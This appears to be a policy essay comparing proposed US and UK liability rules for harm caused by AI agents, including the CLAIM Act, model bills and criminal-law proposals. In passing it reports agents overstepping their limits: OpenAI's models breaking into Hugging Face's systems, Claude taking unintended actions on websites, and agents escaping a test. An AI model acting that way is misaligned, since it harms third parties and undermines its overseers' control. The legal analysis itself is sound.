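Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, oversight would still save a developer money by preventing harm, but it would not reduce what the developer owed for harm that happened anyway.

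Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs with other unusually dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals, for which the law already imposes strict liability. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate that strict liability should cover both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury. Under that rule, deployers, like developers, could not use good oversight as a defense.

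The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary from the institute, defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over twelve months, so $50,000 of property damage at each of 20,000 businesses would qualify.

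That bill exempts deployers and integrators. A hospital that ignored its agent's alarms for a month would owe nothing under it, though victims could still sue the hospital for negligence.

The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms and has more detailed provisions on oversight. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider the developer's testing, its monitoring after release, and whether a person could really have stopped the harm. An approval button would not protect the developer if people could not use it in time under realistic conditions. Following a regulation or an industry standard would not by itself rule out liability.

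Developers would also have to keep records of tests, incidents and the model's behavior for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt the developer's case. This is a useful alternative to rewarding companies for keeping logs. Strict liability normally discourages companies from keeping logs because logs help the victim, but under this rule missing logs would help the victim too. However, the duty does not extend to deployers, who often hold the only record of who read an alert or approved an action.

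Under the bill, if a model was defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. A court would divide the loss among them by considering how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, what information each had, and how close each was to the harm. A deployer that lacked information could get a smaller share, but its closeness to the harm might increase its share even if it had supervised the agent well. A one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes the bill as protecting small companies from unfair contracts, and the bill would void clauses that require others to indemnify a developer. However, joint liability would still let a victim collect the whole award from a small deployer first.

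### Prosecuting the company for what its agent did

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would extend corporate criminal law to cover AI systems. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law would treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as it treats an employee's. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS chose the agent's task and benefited from its work, while Anthropic shaped the model's behavior and earned money from its use. A court would have to decide how much control and benefit were enough, and both companies might meet the standard.

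Slabe objects that the quality of a company's safeguards would then have no bearing on its guilt. Safeguards could still matter outside the verdict. Prosecutors could decline to charge a careful company, and a judge could reduce its fine for having an effective program, as judges can for crimes by employees, though few companies have received that reduction. Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such a pattern could be difficult and expensive to prove.

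Slabe proposes a new offense instead, modeled on the UK's fraud law. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, but not that anyone intended the harm. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

Deployment includes both public release and internal use, so the offense would cover a laboratory whose agents escaped from a test. It would not cover a shop that used another company's model, because the shop did not develop the model. Other laws would still govern deployers' oversight.

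Similar ideas exist in American law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction for violations he had not personally committed, but said that executives who were powerless to prevent violations could raise that as a defense. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program.

Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the stigma of a conviction and could deter useful research. He expects few convictions but hopes that examining companies' safeguards in public trials would change how the industry behaves. Skansen's case suggests a problem, because other companies learn very little from a jury verdict without reasons. The statute or official guidance would therefore have to explain what counts as reasonable.

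| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What good oversight gets a deployer | What good oversight gets a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bribery and fraud offenses | In force | Full defense, but only where a person committed the crime | The same |
| Texas act | In force | No liability to the state for violations it finds itself | The same |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Replaced before it took effect | Presumption of care; a defense if it found and fixed the violation | The same |
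| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Nothing, since poor supervision alone does not make it liable | A defense to negligence, but not to strict liability for a defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed by two senators | Less risk that a court finds it reckless | In effect, a full defense |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Not the draft's target | No defense |
| Institute's product liability bill | Model bill | Possibly a smaller share of the loss | Evidence that the model was not defective |
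| Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Model bill | Exempt regardless of oversight | No defense |
| Diamantis's proposal | Academic proposal | Possibly no charge or a lower fine | The same |
| Slabe's offense | Academic proposal | Outside the offense unless it also developed the system | Full defense |

### The White House's reliance on liability

The Trump administration prefers liability under existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, takes a similar view. Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, also relied on judge-made law, and combined it with transparency rules and a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork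 of state regulation.

This policy does not settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Eastland (2026) found in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents address who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. Federal policy is also inconsistent on this point. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework under which developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools and Congress should avoid open-ended liability rules.

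Lawsuits also require victims who are willing to sue. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. It formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. A car rental firm that has lost its bookings has fewer such reasons not to sue, but many other victims may never learn that an agent harmed them.

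After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, the White House's AI task force told companies on October 9, 2026, to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. Eastland reports that the task force warned it would not tolerate "delayed notification" but did not specify the consequences.

The legal basis for that warning is uncertain. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in. The warning could also discourage a company that discovers an old incident from reporting it, because the company gains nothing by coming forward if the government punishes a late report as severely as silence. The government would do better to set a short reporting period that starts when the company discovers the incident, and to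 punish silence much more heavily than delay. The Justice Department already offers leniency to companies that report their own crimes, but an agent's unintended action may not be a crime.

Congress could require oversight directly instead of rewarding it. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require the largest developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties. Such a law can punish poor oversight before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't depend on victims suing. However, these duties would fall on developers, so a careless deployer would still have little to fear until its agent did harm.

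### Better oversight or better paperwork?

A full defense gives companies the strongest reason to meet whatever standard the statute sets. Suppose a deployer has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $900,000 loss, so its expected liability is $18,000 a year. An oversight program that costs $12,000 a year would halve the chance of harm. Under strict liability, the program would save the company only $9,000, so the company wouldn't buy it. If the program also gave the company a full defense, the company would buy it because it would save $18,000.

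That is not clearly an improvement, since society pays $12,000 to prevent $9,000 of expected harm, and victims still bear the other $9,000. A full defense works well only if the legislature chooses a standard worth its cost, which is difficult because AI products change quickly.

A full defense also tempts companies to adopt cosmetic oversight programs if courts are likely to accept them, as judges often accepted employers' untested procedures in discrimination cases.

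Some designs make these rewards harder to exploit. The UK laws and Slabe's offense require the company to prove that its procedures were good enough, so missing evidence counts against it. The AI LEAD Act and the institute's product liability bill treat compliance with a standard as evidence but not as a complete defense. Safe harbors for following NIST's framework are easier to exploit because the framework sets no minimum results. The Texas approach of rewarding a company for finding its own violation is sounder, but it doesn't protect a company whose careful testing found no problem before the accident.

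### Small deployers

Rewards for oversight programs tend to favor large companies, because part of a program's cost is the same at any size. A shop with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing a $200,000 loss has an expected liability of $1,000 a year, so it would not pay $12,000 for a program that protected it from liability. A chain of 300 such shops has an expected liability of $300,000 a year and would pay $60,000 for one program that covered them all, so it would get the defense while the single shop remained fully liable.

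Legislatures have mostly responded with exemptions. Colorado's 2024 act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its program requirements, and the UK's fraud offense applies only to large organizations. Pearson (2026, *Arizona State Law Journal*) would go further by giving end users of AI a "negligence shield", arguing that the technology is too complex and unpredictable for existing liability rules.

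An exemption makes sense for tasks that a small deployer can't perform, such as testing a model for rare failures, but less sense for tasks that only the deployer can perform. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup outside Railway and stored its access token more carefully, at little cost. A statute could reward small deployers only if they had taken a short list of such measures, which courts could check quickly.

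### Who pays the victim?

Protecting careful companies from lawsuits leaves some victims without compensation. Negligence law already does this, as defenders of safe harbors can point out, but a safe harbor based on a fixed standard goes further. It can also protect a company that met the standard but was careless in some way the standard didn't cover.

The proposals that make developers strictly liable avoid this problem, but they prevent courts from rewarding good oversight in the verdict. They may also make deployers less careful, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model. A strict liability statute should therefore let the developer seek contribution from a deployer whose poor oversight helped cause the harm.

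A legislature could also let good oversight reduce only the payments meant to punish a company. Colorado's new law does this with its 60-day correction period, which can spare a company civil penalties but does not reduce what it owes a victim under other laws. Most lawsuits over AI agents will involve no fine from a regulator, so the main punitive payment would be punitive damages. The *Kolstad* rule can already protect employers from punitive damages in discrimination cases. A statute could extend that protection to companies that use or build AI agents, but require them to prove that their oversight worked. Victims would still receive full compensation, and the protection would be valuable to a large company, since punitive damages made up most of what Tesla owed after the Key Largo crash.
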